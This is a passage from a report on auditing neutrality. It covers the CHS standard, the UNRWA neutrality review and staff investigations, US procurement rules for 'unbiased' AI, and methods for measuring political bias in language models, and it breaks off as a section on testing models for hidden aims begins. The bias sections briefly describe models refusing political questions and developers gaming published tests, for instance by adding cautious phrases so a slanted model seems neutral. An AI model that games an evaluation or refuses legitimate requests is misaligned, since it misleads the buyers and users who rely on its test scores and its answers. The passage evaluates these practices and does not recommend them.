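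The 2025 guide partly addresses this. In its advice on 9.3, CHS Alliance tells auditors to explore how an organisation ensures that accepting resources does not compromise its independence. They might ask for its fundraising policy or a list of the kinds of donor it refuses. However, the guide states that its advice adds no requirements, and it sets no minimum share of free funds. Auditors also have no question to ask communities under 9.3. The framework omits such questions where people may not clearly perceive the result, or where another requirement already covers it. Abu Sa'Da's finding that the public knew little about MSF's funding suggests that asking them would not have helped much in this case.

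The guide's advice on coordination, under 6.1, is to consider how far an organisation supports the host government, which is responsible for planning relief. Where the authorities are a party to the conflict, organisations should use the humanitarian principles to judge how independent the authorities are, and put the interests of affected people first. An auditor could use this passage to question an organisation that let one side direct its convoys. But 6.1 is about coordination, so an organisation that cooperated too closely with a warring government might score well on it.

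Leaving neutrality and independence out of the tested requirements is defensible. Many organisations that campaign for justice also deliver good aid, and a strict test of neutrality might have deterred them from using the standard. The 2024 edition is also open to companies and public authorities, and a government department would struggle to show that it is independent of government. But the standard's introduction could easily lead a donor to assume that a certified organisation has passed a test on all four principles.

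The certificate is some evidence of impartiality, since an organisation that openly favours one group should have trouble meeting requirement 2.2. It is much weaker evidence of neutrality, because an organisation that campaigns for one side in accurate and respectful language, while helping people according to need, would probably pass about as often as one that stays out of the conflict. A donor who needs to know whether an organisation is neutral has to commission a separate examination, like the one in 2024 of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

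## The 2024 review of UNRWA's neutrality

The UN General Assembly set up UNRWA, the United Nations Relief and Works Agency for Palestine Refugees in the Near East, in 1949. It runs schools, clinics and relief programmes in Gaza, the West Bank, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria, and about 99% of its more than 32,000 workers are local. In January 2024 Israel gave UNRWA's head, Philippe Lazzarini, the names of 12 employees it suspected of taking part in the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023. Those attacks killed some 1,200 people, according to UN News' *Nine UNRWA staff to be fired for potential role in 7 October*. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, Lazzarini announced on 26 January that he would immediately end the contracts of several staff.

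Sixteen governments then suspended or paused about $450 million in funding, according to the United Nations' *Independent Review of Mechanisms and Procedures to Ensure Adherence by UNRWA* (2024). They wanted more information about what had happened and stronger safeguards against a repeat.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, started two inquiries. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) investigated whether particular UNRWA employees had joined the attacks. A separate group under Catherine Colonna, a former French foreign minister, reviewed whether UNRWA was doing everything it could to stay neutral and respond to serious allegations.

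OIOS investigated the conduct of individuals, while Colonna's group mostly reviewed UNRWA's mechanisms for ensuring neutrality. Neither could answer the other's question, because an agency with excellent rules can still employ someone who secretly fights for Hamas, and an agency with hardly any rules may happen to employ nobody who does.

### What Colonna's group examined

Colonna's group started work on 13 February 2024 and took nine weeks. Three institutes, from Sweden, Norway and Denmark, did the research, and Colonna took responsibility for the final text. The group interviewed or met more than 200 people and had direct contact with 47 countries and organisations. It visited UNRWA sites in Amman, Jerusalem and the West Bank and spoke to staff in Gaza, but did not list Gaza among its visits. Guterres had appointed the group in consultation with Lazzarini, so UNRWA's head had some say in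 who reviewed the agency.

The group found that UNRWA had many rules on neutrality. UNRWA requires its staff to be neutral, and to be seen as neutral, even in their free time. Its Code of Ethics treats attending a political demonstration as misconduct, and any involvement with an armed group such as Hamas as a breach of neutrality. But the Ethics Office, which advises all 32,000 workers on the code, had three staff.

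UNRWA's vetting looked thorough on paper. Job applicants declared any criminal offences and supplied a letter from the local authorities confirming a clean record. UNRWA checked their names against the UN sanctions list, and rechecked everyone it paid. It also screened its contractors, suppliers and the people it helped, about 8 million records a year, and had never found a match.

That clean result is no evidence of whether staff belong to Hamas, because the UN Security Council has not put Hamas or Islamic Jihad on the list. A Hamas fighter whom the Council has never named would pass. The Bank of Palestine, which pays staff in Gaza and the West Bank, also uses the EU's sanctions list, but such checks can only find people who are already listed. Colonna's group concluded that UNRWA could not vet its staff sufficiently without help from intelligence services.

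UNRWA sent Israel a list of its staff in Gaza, the West Bank and East Jerusalem every year. Israel had raised no concerns based on these lists since 2011, but Israeli officials told the review group that they used the lists to register people for diplomatic immunity, not to vet them, and that the lists had lacked identity numbers until March 2024. If so, the absence of objections was weak evidence that staff had no ties to terrorist organisations. After receiving the March list, Israel announced that many employees belonged to such organisations, but it had not supplied supporting evidence by the time Colonna reported. Misbar's *Colonna Report Israel Fails to Provide Evidence of UNRWA Staff's Alleged Terrorist* (2024) gives Israel's figure as more than 2,135.

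Inspections of buildings had a similar weakness. UNRWA is supposed to inspect each of its roughly 1,000 installations every quarter, often with a team of two. Inspectors most often recorded missing UN signs, no-weapons signs and UN flags. These faults are easy to see and fix, unlike tunnels and hidden weapons, which UNRWA has no police or military investigators to look for.

Most complaints about staff concerned social media posts, and most of those complaints came from outside the agency. UNRWA received an average of 21 allegations of neutrality breaches a year between 2017 and 2022, which is very few for its size. Colonna's group suspected underreporting, since reporting or investigating a colleague in Gaza may be dangerous. UNRWA had assigned an international investigator to Gaza shortly before the October attacks, but had to evacuate the investigator when the war began.

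The group also examined what UNRWA teaches. The agency uses the textbooks of whichever authority governs the area, so that pupils can move on to other local schools. UNRWA's own reviewers had found problems on 3.85% of pages in the Palestinian Authority's textbooks for 2022/23, such as maps that left Israel unlabelled. Colonna called such content a grave violation of neutrality "even if marginal". UNRWA trains teachers to discuss these passages critically with their pupils. The page count can't show whether teachers do this, and a bad map and incitement to violence count the same, so Colonna recommended random inspections of lessons.

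The staff unions may have been the hardest problem to fix with a new policy. Political factions competed in union elections, and threats had forced many UNRWA directors to move to other posts. The Advisory Commission of donor and host governments had not agreed to discuss the unions' neutrality because the subject was too sensitive.

### A better system with persistent breaches

Colonna concluded that UNRWA had "a more developed approach to neutrality than other similar UN or NGO entities", but that problems with its neutrality persisted. Defenders have tended to quote the first finding and critics the second. The two are compatible because the comparison concerns mechanisms, while the problems concern what people did, wrote or taught.

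UNRWA also needs more mechanisms than most agencies because it faces more risk. It employs its own teachers and doctors, nearly all from the population it serves, and in Gaza they worked under Hamas's rule. Even with much better controls, UNRWA could have more breaches than another agency. In a hypothetical example, UNRWA would have 100 breaches a year without controls and the other agency would have 10. If UNRWA's controls prevent 60% of its breaches and the other agency's prevent 20%, UNRWA has 40 and the other agency has eight.

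UN documents cite the favourable half of Colonna's findings more often. The United Nations' *UNRWA Strategic Assessment* (2025) cites her as confirming that UNRWA has one of the most robust neutrality frameworks of any comparable organisation. This fairly describes her finding on the framework, but a donor who concluded that UNRWA's staff are more neutral than other agencies' staff would be going beyond her evidence.

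### The investigation of 19 employees

OIOS began with the 12 names from January. Further allegations in March and April brought the total to 19 people, all in Gaza. The United Nations' *Note to correspondents* (2024) announced the results that August:

| What OIOS found | Employees | What UNRWA did |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence of involvement | 1 | Took the person back |
| Insufficient evidence of involvement | 9 | Said that appropriate measures would follow |
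| Evidence that they may have been involved | 9 | Ended their contracts |

Lazzarini (2024) described the last group more cautiously, saying that the evidence, "if authenticated and corroborated", could indicate that the nine may have been involved. Israeli officials kept the originals of Israel's material, and OIOS could not independently authenticate the copies it had received.

OIOS has not published its full report, so most of what outsiders know about its reasoning comes from critics. Kaplan and Bottary (2025), in *Identified Deficiencies in the United Nations (UN) Office of Internal Oversight Services*, write that OIOS considered the lack of authentication a problem under the UN's "clear and convincing" standard for misconduct. This standard requires much more than showing that something is more likely than not. Suppose the evidence made involvement 60% likely for each of nine people.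 About five of them would probably have been involved, but an investigator applying the higher standard could not find misconduct by any of them.

UNRWA ended the contracts of the other nine "in the interest of the Agency", which did not require it to prove misconduct, so their dismissal doesn't establish that they took part. A finding of "insufficient evidence" also doesn't clear the people who were kept on or whose cases were closed.

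The Washington Free Beacon's *How the UN Tossed Out Israeli Intel To Downplay UNRWA's Ties* describes several cases from a confidential copy of the report. The Free Beacon is a conservative American outlet hostile to UNRWA, but it quotes enough to show what the investigators had to decide. In one recorded phone call, a man alleged to be an employee's son said he was inside Israel and had taken a hostage. Israel said the employee had helped him. OIOS thought the other speaker sounded like "a parent outraged by his errant son's conduct". OIOS was judging a man's attitude from his tone of voice, and a careful listener could easily have disagreed.

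In another case, Israel supplied a text message that allegedly told an employee to bring two anti-tank missiles to a location on the day of the attacks. The employee denied involvement. OIOS found no evidence beyond Israel's material that he had acted on the message, and judged the evidence insufficient. That judgment is defensible if the question is whether he took part in the attacks. But if the message was genuine, it would be strong evidence that he belonged to an armed group, since such an order would not usually go to an outsider.

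Kaplan and Bottary's best objection is that OIOS did not draw conclusions about membership, and they quote OIOS saying so. UNRWA's Code of Ethics already treated involvement with Hamas's armed wing as a breach of neutrality, and in June 2024, while OIOS was still investigating, UNRWA issued a directive that explicitly banned membership of armed groups. An employee could therefore have broken UNRWA's neutrality rules without doing anything OIOS was asked to establish.

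Kaplan and Bottary's objection about authentication is weaker. They argue that nobody could independently authenticate material captured from Hamas, and that OIOS had no evidence of forgery. But an examiner with access to a captured phone can test more than one who has only a copy of its messages, and a lack of evidence of forgery doesn't authenticate a document, particularly when it comes from one side in a war. Still, if OIOS could not confirm anything without the originals, its findings depended partly on what Israel was willing to hand over. They also complain that OIOS did not disclose the keywords it used to search staff emails. Without the keywords, no outsider can tell how much weight to give a search that found nothing.

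### A wider American investigation

Kaplan and Bottary work for the inspector general's office of USAID, the American aid agency. The office is legally independent of the agency and has been running its own investigation, which covers Hamas membership as well as participation in the attacks. *USAID Inspector General's Continuing Investigation Leads to Referral* announces that the office has referred 101 current or former UNRWA staff to the US State Department, bringing the total to 108. The office wants the department to consider barring them from US-funded work. The referred staff include school principals, medical workers and a teacher who was allegedly ordered to transport two anti-tank missiles during the attacks. The teacher may be the man in whose case OIOS found insufficient evidence.

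Referrals are accusations by investigators, and someone else still has to review the evidence. The State Department had debarred one former school principal by the time of that announcement, and USAID OIG later reported that it had proposed debarring three more. The department isn't a disinterested judge, since a spokesman said the administration seeks UNRWA's "full dismantlement", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *UN Sought to 'Cover-Up' UNRWA Staff's Role in Oct 7 Attack*. Even so, the referrals cover many more people than OIOS looked at and address a broader question, so the OIOS figures aren't an estimate of how many UNRWA employees belonged to Hamas.

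The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion in October 2025 on Israel's obligations towards the UN's work in the Palestinian territories. According to the Washington Free Beacon, the court called claims of UNRWA's involvement with Hamas "not substantiated". That phrase means that the evidence before the court did not establish the claims, not that they are false. The court gave its opinion before most of the American referrals. Kaplan and Bottary put the number of referrals at 17 that December.

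In June 2026 UNRWA dismissed another 70 employees in Gaza. It denied that it was responding to the American findings, according to the headline of JNS's *UNRWA fires 70 staffers after U.S. watchdog probe into alleged terror ties*. *Refuting UNRWA's Colonna Report*, by UN Watch, an advocacy group that campaigns against UNRWA, reports that the agency cited a safety and security assessment and said the dismissals were "not part of a disciplinary process" and did not confirm the allegations. As in 2024, UNRWA removed people under suspicion without deciding whether the suspicion was correct. That may protect the agency, but donors cannot count the breaches and innocent employees cannot clear their names.

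### Counting the 50 recommendations

Colonna made 50 recommendations. UNRWA's summary of the review (2024) notes that most were for UNRWA, but some were for others, including Israel, the governments that host refugees and other UN bodies. In January 2025 UNRWA (2025) expected to have completed six by the end of March and 25 by the end of the year. UNRWA's *One Year On* (2025) reported 20 complete by June, and its *Quarterly Implementation Progress Overview* (2025) reported 21 by the end of September.

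By mid-2026 the figure had reached 40. A United Nations speaker described 40 recommendations as fully implemented and the other ten as under way. UN Watch, citing UNRWA's report for the second quarter of 2026, says that the agency had presented 40 to a working group for endorsement, which is a slightly weaker claim. UN Watch also gives UNRWA's totals by category, which show where progress was quickest:

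| Category | Complete by mid-2025 | Complete by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with donors | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Governance | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Management and oversight | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Neutrality of staff | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Neutrality of installations | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The remaining recommendations concern education, unions and cooperation with other agencies. In mid-2025 UNRWA had completed none of the six on unions.

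UNRWA first decides whether a recommendation is complete. Its Neutrality Task Force, a group of senior staff under the deputy head for operational support, validates each decision. A working group of the Advisory Commission then reviews the evidence and endorses the closure. This gives the commission's member governments a say, but UNRWA supplies the evidence they review, and Colonna had criticised the commission for avoiding awkward questions about neutrality. When UNRWA reported 21 completions in October 2025, the commission had not yet formally acknowledged any of them.

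UNRWA also changed what it counts as "complete". It says it first took a broad, long-term view of completion, then adopted the "minimum viable product", a software development term for the simplest version of a product that works. It now closes a recommendation once it has met the core objective through a concrete step, such as issuing a policy, starting a training programme or putting an oversight mechanism into operation, though work may continue afterwards. The early forecasts and the later totals are therefore not directly comparable, and the change may explain part of the jump to 20 completions by June 2025.

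By this definition, completion mostly measures procedure. For example, Colonna recommended continuous vetting of staff. According to UN Watch, UNRWA closed that recommendation in early 2026 after finishing a pilot of commercial vetting and a costed plan, but it was still exploring how to phase in the vetting if it could find the money. It also closed a recommendation on training supervisors after training a total of 189, with none in Gaza, where the allegations had arisen.

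Other closures are easier to defend. Colonna asked UNRWA to "explore" new governance arrangements, and it did so by proposing an executive board to its member states, who alone can create one. If UNRWA had only wanted a high score, it could also have closed some of the harder items it has left open, including those on inspecting its buildings for military misuse and on an outside evaluation of its investigators.

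According to figures that UN Watch quotes, UNRWA's new Neutrality Investigations Unit received 40 complaints in 2025, opened 31 investigations, finished 22 and substantiated 13 allegations. These figures are some evidence about conduct, but they only cover breaches that somebody reported, which is also the weakness of the ethics hotlines in company audits. UN Watch contrasts the 13 cases with the 108 American referrals, but this comparison is limited because the referrals include former staff, cover a different period and are mostly untested.

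### The dispute over what completion shows

UN Watch argues that UNRWA has substituted process for substance. It is right that an online ethics course won't identify somebody who knowingly works for Hamas, and that software which monitors public posts can't detect posts in private groups. An employee who stops posting also hasn't necessarily become more neutral, as UN Watch points out. But its evidence doesn't show that the Colonna review was a political manoeuvre designed to give donors "cover". The reviewers were asked to examine procedures, so their procedural recommendations reveal little about why the UN commissioned the review.

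IMPACT-se's *Analysing UNRWA's Response to the UN Independent Review (Colonna Report)* (2026) similarly finds limited evidence of meaningful implementation. IMPACT-se monitors and criticises textbooks and testified to Colonna's review, so it is also a party to the dispute. It accuses UNRWA of unilaterally lowering the threshold for completion, according to JNS's *UNRWA deceives donors over Colonna reform compliance, report finds*. UNRWA's own description confirms that the method changed. That does not show the new method is deceptive, since UNRWA published it and says it makes progress easier to track.

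UNRWA's strongest defence is that it can't do what its critics want on its own, because it has no intelligence service and depends on governments to tell it who belongs to an armed group. Colonna warned that her measures would have a significant effect only with the support of Israel, the Palestinian Authority and the host countries. Since January 2025, Israeli law has barred officials from any contact with UNRWA, which blocks the exchange of staff lists and screening results that she recommended. UNRWA isn't to blame for the law, but it still counts the recommendation on sharing lists as complete, although Israel can no longer officially respond by naming people it suspects.

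UNRWA could test some of the new measures without settling the whole argument about its neutrality. It could give its vetting contractor the names of people whose links to Hamas are well established, mixed with a random selection of other staff, and see how many the contractor flags. It could also ask outside engineers to reinspect a random sample of accessible buildings, as the colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. A poor result would show that a completed recommendation doesn't work. A good result wouldn't cover people whose links nobody has identified, but donors would learn far more from it than from another recommendation marked complete.

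Such tests would not satisfy BADIL (2024), a Palestinian refugee rights group based in Bethlehem, because it objects to the criterion itself. BADIL argues that the review based its concept of neutrality on Israel's definition of terrorism. If so, UNRWA would be taking a side by enforcing it. The objection overstates Israel's role, since the United States and the EU, both major donors when the crisis began, also designate Hamas as a terrorist organisation. Neutrality would also require a ban on belonging to any armed group in the conflict, whether or not the group was labelled terrorist. But BADIL reasonably questions who sets the criterion. The UN Security Council has not listed Hamas, so UNRWA is following its donors rather than the UN's own list when it treats the group as terrorist.

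## Political neutrality of AI models

In July 2025 President Trump made political neutrality a condition of selling large language models (LLMs) to the US government. His executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), covers the text-generating models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Agencies may buy only LLMs that developers built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means being a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

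Aid organisations can stay neutral by keeping out of political controversies, but people ask chatbots about those controversies. In the week before Britain's 2024 election, 13% of eligible voters used chatbots for election information, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank.

### What the rule requires and how agencies apply it

The two principles combine several requirements, which need different evidence:

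| Requirement | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Users can readily see any partisan judgment built into the model | Documents, such as the model's published instructions |
| Responses do not favour an ideology | Measurement of many responses |
| Factual answers are truthful | Measurement against known answers |
| Developers did not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments | Training records and internal messages, from which an auditor can only infer intent |

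The order lets vendors meet the first requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. An agency can check the system prompt for political instructions, but training can also give a model a slant that does not appear in those instructions.

In December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires them to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, user guides, and a way for users to report biased output. A vendor could supply all four for a strongly partisan model. Agencies may also request the results of the vendor's own bias tests, but the guidance sets no pass mark. Hickok (2026)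 criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The guidance also omits "such as DEI", the order's only example of a dogma, when restating the neutrality principle, which makes the criterion look more even-handed than it does in the order.

Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and two large buyers have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, first drafted a contract clause that banned "partisan or ideological judgments", according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). Its June draft still required models to follow the "unbiased AI principles", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause, mandatory from 19 October, mostly drops that requirement. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make models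 accurate and objective, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA can still run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, said the changes reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

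The Pentagon kept both principles. Its October guidance gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written notice about output that seems to violate the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) predicts that the first practical test will come when the department starts using the new wording to buy models. Deciding whether a disputed answer is an isolated lapse or part of a pattern will require measurement, and researchers have developed at least three methods.

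### Paired prompts

One way to test a model's political neutrality is to make the same kind of request from two opposing political viewpoints and compare the responses. Anthropic, which develops Claude, automated this method in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics in American politics. Some prompts asked for essays or jokes, and others for an assessment of the evidence.

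In an invented example, a model separately answers the prompts "Argue that states should keep the death penalty" and "Argue that states should abolish the death penalty". A second model, the grader, compares the answers' evidence and persuasiveness and judges whether the first is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful.

Suppose a model's case for keeping the death penalty cites crime statistics and court rulings, while its case for abolishing it makes only a general appeal to mercy. The grader might assign 55% probability to "first is better", 5% to "second is better" and 40% to "similarly helpful". Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* counts a pair as even-handed if "similarly helpful" gets more than about half the probability, so this pair fails. If better evidence in the second answer raised the probability of "similarly helpful" to 60%, the pair would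 pass. The model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and tested six models:

| Model | Even-handed pairs | System prompt during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Meta's |

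Anthropic used a system prompt to instruct Claude to be even-handed, and it acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably change the results. The prompt may therefore account for part of the gap between Claude and GPT-5, although Gemini ranked first without a system prompt.

The score doesn't show which side a model favours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, treating the two sides unequally in about 81 of the 1,350 pairs. It would have the same score whether it favoured the left in 80 of those pairs or the pairs split 41 to 40. That split matters more than the total to a buyer worried about partisan bias.

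Anthropic also measured how often models refused and how often they acknowledged opposing views. Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the time and acknowledged opposing views 35% of the time. For both measures, the grader rates each answer in a pair separately, and the test averages the two ratings. If the grader gave one answer a 95% probability of being full of caveats and the other 15%, the average would be 55%, and the pair would count as acknowledging opposing views. A model that adds caveats only to conservative arguments is biased in a way a buyer would want to know about. The opposing-views measure would miss this bias, though the main even-handedness score might catch it.

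The method also assumes that the grader is neutral. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a subsample, and it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

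Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 for these two graders. With observed agreement of 92%, that implies chance agreement of about 82%, so the graders' agreement was a little over halfway between chance and perfect. They differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said the issue was complex, while Claude failed it. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on which model did the grading.

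Two AI graders can also agree because they share a bias. In an independent audit, *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models label the politics of news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. Comparing two answers for helpfulness is probably a safer task, because the grader doesn't have to decide where the political centre is.

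### Grading each response for bias

OpenAI asks a grader to identify bias. It wrote about 500 prompts for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. The immigration prompts include a liberal question about why the country funds "racist border militarization", a neutral question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, and a conservative complaint that the country "is being invaded".

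GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, then grades each response for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without good reason

It combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did.

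A developer can learn more about what went wrong from this method than from paired prompts, because it shows whether a model tends to offer opinions or to leave out one side. But the score depends on OpenAI's idea of objectivity. The company wrote reference answers to illustrate its own published standards and used them to design and check the grading, so an organisation with different standards could mark the same responses quite differently. Even the reference answers did not score zero.

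OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased without exceeding the estimate.

### Asking users

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies about 30 political issues. They then showed Americans pairs of answers, without naming the models, and asked them to judge the answers' partisan slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or 18 each.

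*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that users perceived nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in models from seven. Users rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, with a perceived slant about four times that of Google's. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

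In one example, the answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba was that the United States should abolish the death penalty because abolition "promotes fairness". The answer left out victims' families and deterrence, and users rated it as left-leaning.

These results are more convincing than an overall average because the two parties agree, and Democrats have little reason to exaggerate a slant towards their own side. Still, both groups could misjudge where the middle is, and a panel in another country might put it somewhere else. Users may also respond to tone. When the researchers told models to be neutral, users perceived less bias and trusted the answers more, but those answers also contained more words such as "balance" and "complex". A developer could therefore make its model seem less slanted by adding cautious phrases to answers that still favour one side.

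### Why the scores conflict

The user ratings and Anthropic's test both put Google's models at the neutral end. Their results differ for xAI, Elon Musk's company. Users rated its models the second most left-leaning, while Grok 4 treated opposing requests equally in 96% of pairs. Users may have rated earlier versions of Grok, but the two methods also measure different things. A model might write equally good essays for and against the death penalty but always choose abolition when asked which policy is right. Paired prompts mostly test essays like these, while users mostly saw answers to direct questions.

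Findings on refusals also conflict. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer two political quizzes, but Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of the requests in Anthropic's test. Both results can be right, because a model may decline to state its own opinions while helping users argue for theirs. Whether the refusals are neutral depends on the criterion. OpenAI counts an unjustified political refusal as bias, but some researchers recommend refusal as a way to approach neutrality.

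Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that auditors should measure several political dimensions, because a model can lean one way on economics and another on culture.

### When the facts favour one side

Equal treatment is a sensible test when people disagree mainly about values, as they do over the death penalty, but it works badly when the evidence is lopsided. If one prompt asked what research supports the view that human activity causes climate change, and another asked what research supports the view that it doesn't, an honest model would have far more to cite for the first. A grader looking for equal evidence would fail the pair unless the model left out good research on one side or inflated weak research on the other, and doing either would violate the executive order's truth-seeking principle.

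Developers make exceptions to political neutrality. Anthropic wants Claude to present multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Somebody has to decide which questions have a consensus and which viewpoints are legitimate, and those decisions can be political too.

User ratings don't solve the problem either. Hall told Harrison that users may see an answer as neutral even if it is factually incorrect. He also suspects that people may perceive even a plain statement of facts as bias, and he and his colleagues plan to test questions on which the facts are clear.

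Testing facts and values separately would help auditors detect political bias. A commenter on the forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* suggests checking whether a model follows evidence and logic equally well whether they favor the left or the right. An auditor could collect well-established facts that are awkward for each party and count the model's errors. An error rate of 4% on facts awkward for Republicans and 15% on facts awkward for Democrats would be good evidence of bias. The test would not require the model to treat all claims as equally well supported. The auditor would still have to choose the facts fairly, perhaps by having people from both parties agree on the list beforehand.

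### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no test could find a fully neutral model, because none can exist. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some political movements reject. A moderate answer is also a political position. Declining to take a side tends to favour whichever side is already stronger, so a chatbot that won't discuss an incumbent's record probably helps the incumbent.

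They also give technical reasons why a model may not be neutral. Developers train models on text and human feedback that contain political biases, and a model's answers vary, so even a model that is neutral on average could sometimes give a biased one. No one could confirm that a developer had achieved neutrality, because the political consequences are too uncertain to measure and an outsider can't fully discern the developer's intentions.

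But Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Applies to | Approximation |
|---|---|
| A single answer | Refuse to answer |
| A single answer | Give related information without answering directly |
| A single answer | Present all reasonable views |
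| A single answer | Take a side but label the bias |
| A whole model | Respond the same way whoever is asking |
| A whole model | Mirror each user's own politics |
| A whole model | Publish the model's biases |
| All available models | Offer models with a variety of biases |

Some kinds of neutrality are incompatible. A model cannot both treat every user alike and mirror each user's politics, so a vendor who promises neutrality without saying which kind gives an auditor no criterion to test against. Each kind also has drawbacks. For example, presenting all reasonable views can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one, and someone still has to decide which views are reasonable.

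One study tested how several models answered questions about rights and political opinion. Direct answers were the standard for questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o answered these directly 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several perspectives on 68.8% of them. Whether Claude was too cautious depends on whether the Declaration counts as settled, which some governments would dispute. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented multiple views 99.3% of the time, and the Chinese model R1 took a side without disclosing its bias about 21% of the time. GPT-4o came closest to the study's standards overall, but it was also the grader, and its labels matched human judgement only 75% of the time in a small check.

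The impossibility of political neutrality is a convincing argument against the claim that a model is neutral by every standard. It is much less of an obstacle to a narrower claim, such as "this model gives the same instructions for registering to vote in conservative and liberal states". An auditor could test that by changing the user's stated location and comparing the answers. She could also test whether a model refuses more requests from one side than the other. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) calls for a clear and consistent definition for this kind of practical use. Ruth Appel, a co-author of the paper on impossibility, also helped create Anthropic's paired-prompt test, so at least one researcher sees no contradiction between the argument and such tests.

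### Developers testing their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote the prompts, chose the criteria and used their own model as the main grader. They also train their models towards the behaviour they measure. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude for answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. This training may well make Claude more even-handed, but it also makes a good score on a closely related test less surprising and less informative about how Claude behaves in situations the test leaves out. The test covers only single answers to short prompts, whereas users often argue with a chatbot over many turns.

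A developer's tests of its own models are more credible when it publishes the method. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so a critic can repeat the test with a different grader or count which political side fared worse in each unequal pair. Within two weeks, it also corrected Sonnet 4.5's published rate of acknowledging opposing views from 28% to 35%. The drawback is that any developer can now train a model on the published prompts.

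A government agency could keep its questions secret, and GSA's new clause allows it to run its own tests. But the government has political interests too. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told FedScoop that an administration with a political agenda could interpret even the softened wording broadly. An outside tester would need to be independent of both the developer and the buyer. It could publish its criteria in advance, have people from opposing parties write the prompts, and hold back a random set of them for each new model.

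## Testing AI models for hidden aims and genuine values

Tests of political neutrality measure a model's writing, but developers also make claims about its values. Anthropic has written a "constitution" setting out how it wants Claude to behave. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model and its test results, Anthropic reported that the model "adheres well" to this constitution. Adherence describes how Claude behaves. Whether Claude holds the constitution's values is a question about its inner state, and answering it first requires deciding what it would mean for a computer program to have a value.

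### What "genuine values" could mean

There are at least three reasonable answers, and each needs different evidence:

| A model genuinely values honesty if... | Evidence for this | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
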